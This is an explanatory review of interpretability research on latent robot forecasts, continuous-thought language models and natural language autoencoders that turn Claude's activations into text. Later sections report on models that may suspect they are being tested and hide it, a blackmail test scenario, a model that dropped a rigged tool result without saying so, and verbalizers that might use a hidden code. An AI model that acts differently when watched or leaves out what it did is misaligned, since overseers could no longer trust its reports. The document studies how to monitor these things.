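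The input to that first step is pure noise, so decoding it would produce only static. The activations can still contain a forecast, because the network has to use the current image and the instruction to predict what the noise should become. Kapoor and colleagues show that the best possible prediction from pure noise is the average of all the plausible futures. That average would look blurry, but it can be enough to tell which object the arm will approach.

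Zhou and colleagues also trained new networks with the noise replaced by zeros or by learned vectors. Average success in three tests fell from 94.2% to 54.9% with zeros and 52.7% with learned vectors, so the extra vectors evidently don't help only by giving the network more room to compute. The researchers think noise works better because the video network had learned to turn noise into a future and had never received the replacements as input.

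Simple-WAM, which was built on this finding, passes noise through the video network once and never produces a video. It succeeded in 79.5% of trials under changed conditions, compared with 67.7% for the version that generates the future, and computed its actions in 74.7 milliseconds instead of 286.9. *Long-WAM* (2026) describes a compromise in which the robot starts generating a video but stops at a noise level of 0.9 and never decodes it into frames.

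Kapoor and colleagues' iWAM, from November 2026, also acts without producing a video, but it is meant to give the action part one particular future instead of an average. The method relies on denoising being reversible. For a given image and instruction, each pattern of starting noise leads to one future, and a researcher can trace that future back to its noise.

1. The researchers train the video network to jump from noise to a future, or from a future back to noise, in one step.
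2. For each demonstration, they trace the recorded future back to its starting noise.
3. They pass this noise through the network once and train the action part on the resulting activations.
4. At run time, the robot draws random noise, passes it through the network once and acts on the activations.

In the unfamiliar DROID simulations, iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of trials, close to the 96.7% achieved by the model that generated the future first. A version with a faster action part succeeded in 91.7% of trials in simulation and 85.0% on a physical robot, and took about a sixth of the time to compute its actions.

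The second step was essential on DROID. When Kapoor and colleagues trained the action part with random noise unrelated to the demonstration, success in the DROID simulations fell below 3%. Zhou and colleagues found that one pass over random noise is enough, which seems to conflict with this result, but they used the LIBERO family of tasks for most of their experiments. The same shortcut also worked well in Kapoor and colleagues' own tests on a variant of LIBERO. The demonstrations in LIBERO are similar to one another, so a random future is usually close to the recorded one. On DROID, the average squared difference between the two was more than ten times as large. An average forecast may therefore be enough only when there is one sensible thing to do next.

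### Swapping in a different future

A more convincing test than adding noise would give the robot a clear, coherent future that calls for a different action. Suppose a table holds a red cup and a blue cup, and the instruction is to pick up the red one. An experimenter could replace the robot's future vectors with those from a run in which it was told to pick up the blue cup, without changing the camera image or the instruction. If the arm went to the blue cup, the imagined future would be determining the target. If it still went to the red cup, the image and instruction would be determining the target directly, bypassing the imagined future.

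Nobody seems to have published this test for a trained robot. The nearest result is in *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where swapping the imagined futures of a normal run and a disturbed one removed 61–94% of the disturbance's effect on the action in all five models that read the future. This is good evidence that the future vectors can strongly influence the action, but it doesn't show that a robot would carry out a different plan if given one.

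Kapoor and colleagues trained the action part on coherent substitute futures, which were complete videos generated from random noise, in place of the recorded ones. In one example, the recording shows the gripper closing at the hinge of a pair of tongs, while the generated video shows it closing too early and squeezing the arms of the tongs shut. The action part fitted the demonstrations much less well with the generated futures than with the recorded ones. If it ignored what happens in the video, the two should have worked equally well. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much a forecast matters, because a recording of what the robot did next reveals the correct action in a way that no real forecast could.

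iWAM would make a run-time test fairly simple. An experimenter could draw many noise patterns for the same scene, decode the future that each one leads to, and pick two that differ clearly, such as a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right. The robot would then act on each pattern in turn. Both futures would come from the model itself and suit the scene, so a failure to follow them would be hard to blame on an artificial mismatch.

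### When the video and the actions disagree

A robot's video can also show success that its actions won't produce. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested for this at four stages of training, with 100 pairs of videos at each stage. In each pair, one video was the robot's own prediction of the future, and the other was a separate world model's prediction of what the robot's chosen actions would lead to. A classifier judged whether each video ended with the task complete. Over the course of training, the share of videos showing success went from 18% to 50% for the robot's own predictions, but stayed between 6% and 13% for the world model's. An observer who trusted the robot's videos would have been far too optimistic, although the world model's videos are also predictions, not records of what a real robot did.

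Disagreement between a robot's predicted actions and the changes it predicts in the scene can warn of failure. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) found that on many tasks, how well the two agree separates successful attempts from failed ones. This check doesn't require knowing whether the video caused the actions.

Generated videos don't always follow the actions they are given, which makes it harder to use a second world model to check the first. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 1,750 sequences of actions and compared the arm's path in each generated video with its path in a simulator. The models had trained on expert demonstrations, and all six did worse on actions that differed from those. The error in the arm's path, on a measure that also includes rotation, grew by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and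 the share of visually broken videos rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. Some videos looked plausible but showed a different movement from the one requested. This limits what an observer can learn from a generated video of an action that the robot rejected. MuZero's simulator had a similar limitation, as it was least accurate for unlikely moves.

Video models can also mispredict how a change to the scene affects what happens next. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested nine general video models on chains of events such as falling dominoes. They removed, moved or resized one object, or changed its mass, and compared the videos generated before and after the change with physical simulations of both scenes. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical even though the change should have altered the outcome. In others, objects that the change should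 not have affected also moved differently. For motion that should have stayed the same, even the best models' overlap with the simulations was only about 0.25 to 0.30 out of 1.

One of the nine was the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, the video model that Fast-WAM and iWAM are built on. The version tested had no robot training. Until someone repeats these tests on the robot versions, removing an object from the camera image and generating a new video is an unreliable way to tell whether the robot's forecast depended on that object.

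## Language models that reason in vectors instead of words

Most language models reason by writing out intermediate steps in words. A *continuous-thought* model instead passes a vector from one step to the next and writes only the answer, much as some of the robots above act on a forecast that never becomes a watchable video. Researchers have decoded these vectors into what look like search trees and steps of arithmetic. Many of these models are small enough to retrain without the mechanism that is supposed to produce such patterns, so researchers can check whether the patterns still appear.

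### How Coconut and CODI are trained

An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every word, picks a word, and takes that word's vector as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that skips the word and feeds the hidden state, called a *thought*, straight back in as the next input. The model does this a fixed number of times, six in the main experiments, and then answers in words.

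Nobody knows in advance what vector a thought should be, so the training starts from written reasoning and gradually removes it.

1. Train the model on problems with every reasoning step written out.
2. Replace the first written step with one or two thoughts, and train again.
3. Replace the first two steps, then the first three, until no written steps are left.

Only the remaining text counts towards the loss, so a thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes next.

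Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, do without the stages. Their model handles each training problem twice, once as a "teacher" with written reasoning and once as a "student" with six thoughts, and training minimizes

loss = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

The first two terms measure errors in predicting the text each run should produce. The last term measures how far the student's activations are from the teacher's at a single point, the colon in "The answer is:". CODI therefore also doesn't specify what each thought should contain. Built on GPT-2, it solved 43.7% of GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, compared with 44.1% for a model that writes out its steps and 19.1% for one that answers directly. Without the last term, it solved 24.5%.

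### What the thoughts look like when decoded

Hao and colleagues also created ProsQA, a set of logic questions about invented concepts. Each question lists statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The model has to find a chain of statements through a graph with many dead ends.

Hao and colleagues decoded the thoughts by interrupting the model after one or two of them, making it continue in words, and recording the probability of each concept it might name next. In one example, "lempus" was the most probable concept after the first thought, at only 0.33. After the second, "rorpus", which lies on a different branch, had a probability of 0.87. The researchers interpreted this as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time instead of committing to one.

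Shen and colleagues decoded CODI's thoughts by passing them through its output layer, as the logit lens does with middle layers. In one maths problem, the thoughts decoded to the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27, with a seemingly meaningless thought after each. The correct intermediate results appeared among the top five decoded words in 97.1% of problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. These figures cover only problems that CODI answered correctly, so they don't show whether a wrong number in a thought leads to a wrong answer.

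The decoded numbers also seem incomplete. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write such numbers as its reasoning, it solved only 34.0% of the problems, or 35.7% when the reasoning also included the arithmetic operators.

### The same patterns in matched controls

Aswal and colleagues tested whether these patterns occur only in models that reason in vectors. They trained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and compared them with four *matched controls*, models that lack one or more of the supposed causes of the patterns.

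- The *pause model* goes through Coconut's training stages, but each thought position receives a fixed learned vector instead of the previous hidden state.
- The *mixed-stage model* keeps Coconut's feedback, but 30% of its training steps come from a stage other than the current one.
- The *written-reasoning model* learned to write out its steps and never trained with thoughts.
- The *base model* is GPT-2 without training on either task.

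The researchers forced the last two to run through thought positions anyway, so that they could decode them in the same way.

On ProsQA, the pause model produced the same apparent search as Coconut, even though it doesn't feed its thoughts back. Between the first thought and the fourth, both models went from spreading probability over several concepts to concentrating it on one. The share of cases in which they ranked a correct concept first rose from 64.9% to 97.3% in the pause model and from 65.1% to 92.9% in Coconut. In the mixed-stage model, which does feed thoughts back, that share fell from 90.7% to 70.9%. The decoded pattern therefore can't be evidence that feeding thoughts back produces a search, though the pause model might still be searching in some other way, since attention carries information between its thought positions.

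For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues measured how often a thought position decoded to a correct intermediate result. They repeated all the tests on models built from a version of Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters.

| Model | GPT-2: problems solved | GPT-2: thoughts matching a result | Llama: problems solved | Llama: thoughts matching a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.8% | 41.5% | 44.6% | 30.2% |
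| Coconut | 35.7% | 45.4% | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Mixed-stage | 30.8% | 42.1% | 51.7% | 9.0% |
| Pause | 26.4% | 62.1% | 26.8% | 58.2% |
| Written-reasoning | 41.9% | 28.2% | 53.3% | 27.4% |
| Base | 1.4% | 0.4% | 7.7% | 30.7% |

How readable a model's thoughts are doesn't reliably indicate how well it reasons. Among the GPT-2 models, the pause model had the most matches but solved fewer problems than Coconut or CODI. Among the Llama models with thoughts, the mixed-stage model solved the most problems and had the fewest matches. Base Llama matched about as often as CODI but solved far fewer problems.

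The alternation between results and meaningless thoughts also appears in the written-reasoning model, which had never trained with thoughts. CODI's match rates at successive positions in GPT-2 were 75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0% and 0.4%, while the written-reasoning model's were 51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3%. The regular alternation disappeared in the Llama version of CODI.

Aswal and colleagues also found that the decoded results rarely appear in order. The chance that a thought matches the step with the same number drops quickly after the first thought. This is weaker evidence against a scratchpad, because if CODI stores a result in every other thought, its third thought should match the second step. Many problems also have so few steps that the later thoughts have no step to match.

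### Taking the thoughts away

The researchers then removed the thoughts from the trained models and measured how many questions they still answered correctly.

| Model | ProsQA, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Pause | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
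| Mixed-stage | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% |

The decoded search comes from ProsQA, where Coconut hardly needs its thoughts, as Hao and colleagues' own results had suggested. A model that went through the training stages without thoughts scored 95.5% on ProsQA, close to Coconut's 97.0%, while one that had thoughts but skipped the stages scored 76.1%. Most of the benefit on ProsQA therefore came from gradually removing written steps during training. Similarly, Fast-WAM's video prediction helped the robot learn but wasn't needed when the robot acted. The thoughts mattered more on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 34.1% and the version without them scored 21.6%.

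Without thoughts, the mixed-stage model unexpectedly improved on arithmetic, perhaps because it went back to reasoning in words. Its training probably kept including problems with written steps.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, ruled out that possibility on ProsQA by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. Removing the thoughts from four Coconut models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered their scores by at most 1.0 percentage point. They also found that the final answer was already the leading concept before the first thought, and suggest that the model solves the problem in a single pass and then copies the answer along.

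The apparent conflict with the decoded search, in which no option clearly leads after one thought, may come from a difference in method. Hao and colleagues prompted the model to write the next step of an argument, whereas Rizvi-Martel and colleagues passed the hidden state through the output layer without such a prompt. The hidden state could encode the answer even when the model gives similar probabilities to several first steps.

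Thoughts can be essential on this kind of task if the model learns it from scratch, without language pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks this way on a simplified ProsQA. When they removed the thoughts, a two-layer network's score dropped from 94.5% to 13.8%, and an eight-layer network's from 95.2% to 53.0%. The thoughts also showed uncertainty between the correct next step and its alternatives, so the search interpretation has better support here.

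Removing a model's thoughts can exaggerate how much it relies on them, because the model may never have trained for that situation. After removal, the Llama pause model scored 3.9% on arithmetic, below base Llama's 7.7%. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 7.7%, below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues measured for a GPT-2 trained to answer directly, so some of these losses must come from the disruption.

### Giving a model the thoughts from another problem

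Activation patching keeps the thoughts in place and changes what they contain. Aswal and colleagues paired each problem with a partner problem that has a different answer. They ran the model on the partner problem (the partner run), then repeated this with activations from the original problem copied in at chosen positions (the patched run). They scored the result as

recovery = 1 − D(patched run) / D(partner run)

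where D measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those in the original run. A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original output, and 0 means that it had no effect.

In the GPT-2 version of Coconut on ProsQA, patching the whole question gave a recovery of about 0.90, while patching all the thoughts gave about 0.07. On arithmetic, the question gave 0.52 and the thoughts 0.69, so when the two came from different problems, the output was closer to the answer to the problem the thoughts came from. CODI's thoughts gave about 0.48 on arithmetic. These arithmetic results are much better evidence than a decoded number that the thoughts carry information the model uses, but patching a whole thought can't show that the decoded number is what it uses.

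Patching also shows that some thoughts affect the answer more than others, so asking whether a model "uses" its thoughts is too simple. On arithmetic, patching any one of Coconut's first three thoughts gave a recovery of about 0.4, but patching the sixth gave only 0.07. An early thought feeds into all the later ones, so changing it can affect the answer through more paths.

The researchers looked for smaller effects by finding the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive. They then rescaled the part of the thought that lies along those directions:

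h → h + (α − 1) h*

Here h is the thought, h* is the sensitive part, and α is the factor that scales that part. An α of 0 deletes it, and an α of 100 makes it a hundred times larger. The control applied the same scaling to an equal number of random directions.

On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive part of the thoughts cut Coconut's score from 35.7% to 9.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. A missing input is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because the thoughts were still there. The same deletion cut CODI's score only from 41.8% to 35.7%.

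On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part of Coconut's thoughts changed nothing, but enlarging it a hundredfold changed 34.4% of answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence comes in degrees and that even thoughts the model doesn't need have some. The arithmetic results support this well. The ProsQA result is harder to interpret because the enlarged part is more than twice as long as the whole original thought. It shows that an extreme change can affect the answer, but not that ordinary thoughts do.

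### The case for structured, steerable thoughts

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a more optimistic conclusion from Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They found that a linear map can turn the models' thoughts into approximations of the hidden states that accompany written reasoning steps, and they call the thoughts faithful encodings of those steps. The similarity may be real, but it also needs to be checked in a matched control.

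Their interventions test more directly what drives the answer. Nudging an early thought towards an answer changed the model's output in 21.5% or 24.1% of cases, depending on the method. Versions of these edits, along with others based on the thoughts' geometry, raised scores on maths and common-sense benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. This shows that thoughts can be steered, which fits Aswal and colleagues' finding that they influence arithmetic answers. But one of the edits moves the thought in whichever direction makes the correct answer more likely, so an improvement from that edit shows that the answer responds to the thought but gives little evidence about whether the model is reasoning better.

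The two studies conflict more directly over swapping thoughts between problems. When Chang and colleagues transplanted a full set of thoughts, only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they transplanted written reasoning. They still describe this as a transfer of plans, because the output shifted towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. Small random shifts might go in that direction about half the time, so this is weak evidence. In GPT-2, by contrast, patched thoughts affected the answers to arithmetic problems more than the question did.

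Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Aswal and colleagues patched activations inside the network after the thought positions had gathered information from the original question. Chang and colleagues edited the thought vectors themselves, so the network could still combine them with the new question. The studies also used different measures, and output probabilities can change substantially without changing the final answer.

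In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero and measured the effect on what they could decode at later steps. In models that write out their reasoning, each step mostly affected the next, but in Coconut, early thoughts often mainly affected the last one, skipping those in between. Someone who reads decoded thoughts as if each led to the next could therefore misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

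Their results also show that a model can appear to decide early or late depending on how its thoughts are read out. They took yes-or-no questions that the model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and measured the support for each answer at every thought. When they scored the two answers with a fixed answer template, one was already well ahead at the first thoughts, but when they decoded the same thoughts with a separate probing prompt, both kept substantial support until the last step.

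### Larger models

Larger models seem to depend less on their thoughts. Li and colleagues tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion. Erasing a single thought changed fewer answers in the stronger models, though it still affected arithmetic more than common-sense questions. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. A larger model may solve more of the problem while reading the question, leaving less to work out in the thoughts.

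However, the trend differs between Coconut and CODI. In Aswal and colleagues' study, patching Coconut's thoughts in the Llama models had little effect on arithmetic, but patching CODI's still recovered much of the original output. CODI's training may therefore be more reliable than Coconut's at producing thoughts that affect a larger model's output.

The largest model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested, QwQ-32B, has 32 billion parameters but had no training in continuous thought. They used a method called Soft Thinking, which replaces each written word with an average of word vectors, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This could let the model pursue several options at once. Swapping the average for the single most likely word left the model's internal vectors almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 out of 1, but the averages had little mixture to lose. They were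 typically about as spread out as an average that gives one word 95% of the weight and another 5%. Soft Thinking therefore rarely keeps several options open in this model. The experiment doesn't show what a model of that size could learn to do if it were trained in continuous thought.

Aswal and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, so some of the difference between graphs and arithmetic may come from training rather than the tasks. They built their matched controls only from GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter Llama, so it is still unknown whether a pause version of an 8-billion-parameter model would produce the same readable steps.

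## A planned rhyme, and text descriptions of a model's activations

Coconut's designers removed the words from its reasoning, but ordinary language models also compute with vectors before writing each word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model represents possible endings, including "rabbit", before it writes the second line. Because it writes one word at a time, it could have chosen a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

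They found this by training a second, more readable network to imitate Claude. The parts of this network, called *features*, tend to respond to recognizable things such as a word or a concept. Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line. What is true of the imitation may not be true of Claude, so the researchers then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude ended the second line with "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it ended the line with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The words leading up to the ending changed too, as we would expect if the planned word shapes the whole line.

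This kind of analysis takes a lot of work for each prompt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more convenient method that turns an activation directly into English.

### From activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer*, V, receives an activation h in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a short description of it. The *reconstructor*, R, reads only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error over many activations:

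error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers convert this into the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Training goes as follows.

1. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points. They ask another Claude model to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there in order to predict the next words.
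2. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. At this stage, the pair explains about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
3. The verbalizer writes descriptions of more activations and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it learned in step 2.
4. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps training on the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

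The finished pairs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Most read a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

A low reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first two steps, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The two models could also develop a private code hidden in normal-looking English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

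### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

The researchers applied the method to the same couplet in a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentions a rabbit and includes possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". To test whether this reflects a plan, they edited the description and converted that edit into a change to the activation.

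1. Change every "rabbit" in the description to "mouse", "habit" to "house", and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. Pass the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and subtract the first result from the second to get a vector Δ.
3. Add this vector to Claude's activation at the line break, so that h becomes h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the size of the change relative to the activation.
4. Let Claude write the second line.

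With α at 0.5 or higher, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the failures. The plan may have most of its influence at a different layer, it may be spread over several words, or the reconstructor may rebuild it imperfectly. A second experiment gives the first reason some support. When they replaced Opus 4.6's whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text, the model's behaviour didn't change. In Haiku 3.5, they read and edited the layer where the 2025 study had located the plan, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

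Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit didn't lead Claude to plan a new rhyme. The researchers acknowledge that the vector might just make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude had planned. Adding the same vector at an unrelated word would help show whether it does that or changes Claude's plan.

Their other steering experiment avoids this problem because the edited text doesn't name the answer. They gave Opus 4.6 a formula that rewards even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description of an activation at the end of the formula so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and steered with the resulting vector. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector.

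The setup is fragile. Changing the size of the reward changes how often Claude gives even numbers, and the original behaviour doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the description captured a belief about the reward, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers bring a penalty. On either reading, the activation influences the choice of number, but the experiment doesn't settle whether what it contains should be called a belief.

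### Invented details

The descriptions of the couplet also contain invented details. One quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. The decoder for LeWAM's imagined frames made a similar error when it drew grey boxes in the wrong places.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on ordinary text and had another Claude model check each claim against the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer correctly identified the subject but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

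Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby words were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read for themes and repetition, and look for independent evidence before they trust a finding. But repetition is only a rough guide. The same verbalizer describes all the activations, and neighbouring activations are often similar, so it can repeat a mistake.

On average, deleting a true claim from a description hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences are too noisy to check individual claims this way. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

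In one investigation, the themes in the verbalizer's descriptions suggested a cause that other evidence then supported. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then returned to its own result. To check this, the researchers traced how features contributed to the answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was reading the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did.

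### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

Anthropic wants to use the method mainly to catch what a model leaves out of its written reasoning. One example is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model treats a situation as a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Researchers can score a Sokoban probe against the moves the network goes on to make, but they have no record of what Claude suspected. If Claude doesn't mention a test, it may not have noticed it, or it may have noticed and not written it down. Asking it afterwards doesn't reliably tell researchers which, because it could reread the conversation and spot clues it had missed, or it could answer dishonestly.

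Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random words from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description of the model's activations at each word. They counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this measure flagged 16% of responses in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, though Claude never wrote there that it suspected a test. It also flagged 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

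The researchers couldn't check these figures directly, so they changed conditions that should make a suspicion stronger or weaker and tested whether the measure rose or fell accordingly.

- They compared 16 evaluations with records of real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of the evaluations, and in seven of those Claude never wrote about being tested. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
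- They steered Claude with a vector taken from prompts that say a test is under way. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this need not be a suspicion of being tested. An activation that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has a benchmark's format, would respond to all three changes in the same way as a suspicion would. The comparisons also don't show that what the verbalizer detected affected Claude's behavior.

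Claude sometimes wrote that the scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer looked like a test, so the researchers could compare the descriptions with what it wrote. The descriptions mentioned a test less often than Claude did, partly because the method sampled only 50 words of a long response. But even descriptions taken right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare conditions. A figure of 26% doesn't mean that Claude is 26% sure it is being tested, and sampling 100 words instead of 50 could only raise the figure.

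### Identifying an activation without describing it

The reconstruction error measures how well a description picks out the right activation, which Šekrst and Geld argue is different from how well it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the error. Even if the second part does affect the error, a false statement can move the rebuilt vector closer to the original, just as a true one can.

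Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a version of this argument on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of several competing descriptions, and the test selected the description whose result was closest to the real activation. This should favour the tool more than relying on a human reader would, since a human never sees the real activation and didn't train alongside the verbalizer.

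The verbalizer's description of a conversation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made false versions of the original description by changing one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright" when the conversation was about trademark compliance. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, changing one claim moved the rebuilt activation 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78 degrees further. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to a false claim.

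The 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval is 47% to 73%. The experiment also relies on the verbalizer's original description being true. If a claim was already wrong, replacing it with another wrong one should not lower the score, and such cases would pull the result towards 50%. So the experiment may exaggerate the problem. However, it tests only claims that someone could check by reading the conversation. An overseer most needs claims about what the model intends, which are harder to check.

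Denamganaï also reports a more direct test by Zhang and Turner, who trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another starting from implausible descriptions. The two explained almost the same share of variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judge rated 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second one's. The judge's accuracy is uncertain, but reconstruction was almost equally good despite the roughly tenfold gap in rated plausibility.

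The rabbit experiment partly answers this objection, because the evidence that "rabbit" played a part in the next line came from using the description to steer Claude and looking at what it wrote. Šekrst and Geld suggest making such checks routine. A researcher would edit the part of a description that is meant to explain what the activation does, then rebuild the activation. If the vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether the model behaves as it should if the explanation is right.

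### Why people's reports have a similar problem

Psychologists have studied a related problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to what influenced their judgments, and explain those judgments using general ideas about why people do things. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants saw photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and then asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice the swap, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

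Šekrst and Geld point out that the researchers in this experiment could tell the explanations were wrong because they had recorded the original choice, whereas nobody has such a record of Claude's suspicions. Later work shows that these reports aren't entirely invented. Rebouillat and colleagues found in 2021 that people combine internal evidence about their decision with outside feedback, and that misleading feedback has more influence when the internal evidence is weak. A verbalizer might likewise combine what an activation contains with a guess about what such an activation usually means.

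The psychologists Ericsson and Simon distinguished people's reports of what they had in mind during a task from their explanations of why they did something, and the reports tend to be more reliable. Applied loosely to Claude, this would mean giving more weight to the word "rabbit" in a description than to a statement about why the model chose it. The comparison has limits, because a person can report thoughts while working, whereas the verbalizer is a separate model that reads one stored vector afterwards.

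### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may give an answer that the activation doesn't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods for this problem. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and has an ordinary language model continue the text. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

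On a common benchmark of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model also scored 64% when it was given the original text instead of activations. A good score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a method has read anything from the model's activations.

Li and colleagues then taught the target model facts about people who don't exist, without teaching them to the verbalizer. When the facts matched stereotypes about the people's names, LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented the names and facts entirely, both methods scored zero on every question.

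They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the target's activations should then have scored zero, but LIT got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the type of question, so it must have been using facts it had learned itself. The zeros in the earlier test are less clear-cut, because the activations may not have held the facts in an easily readable form. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained directly on the activations recovered only 18% to 38% of the facts.

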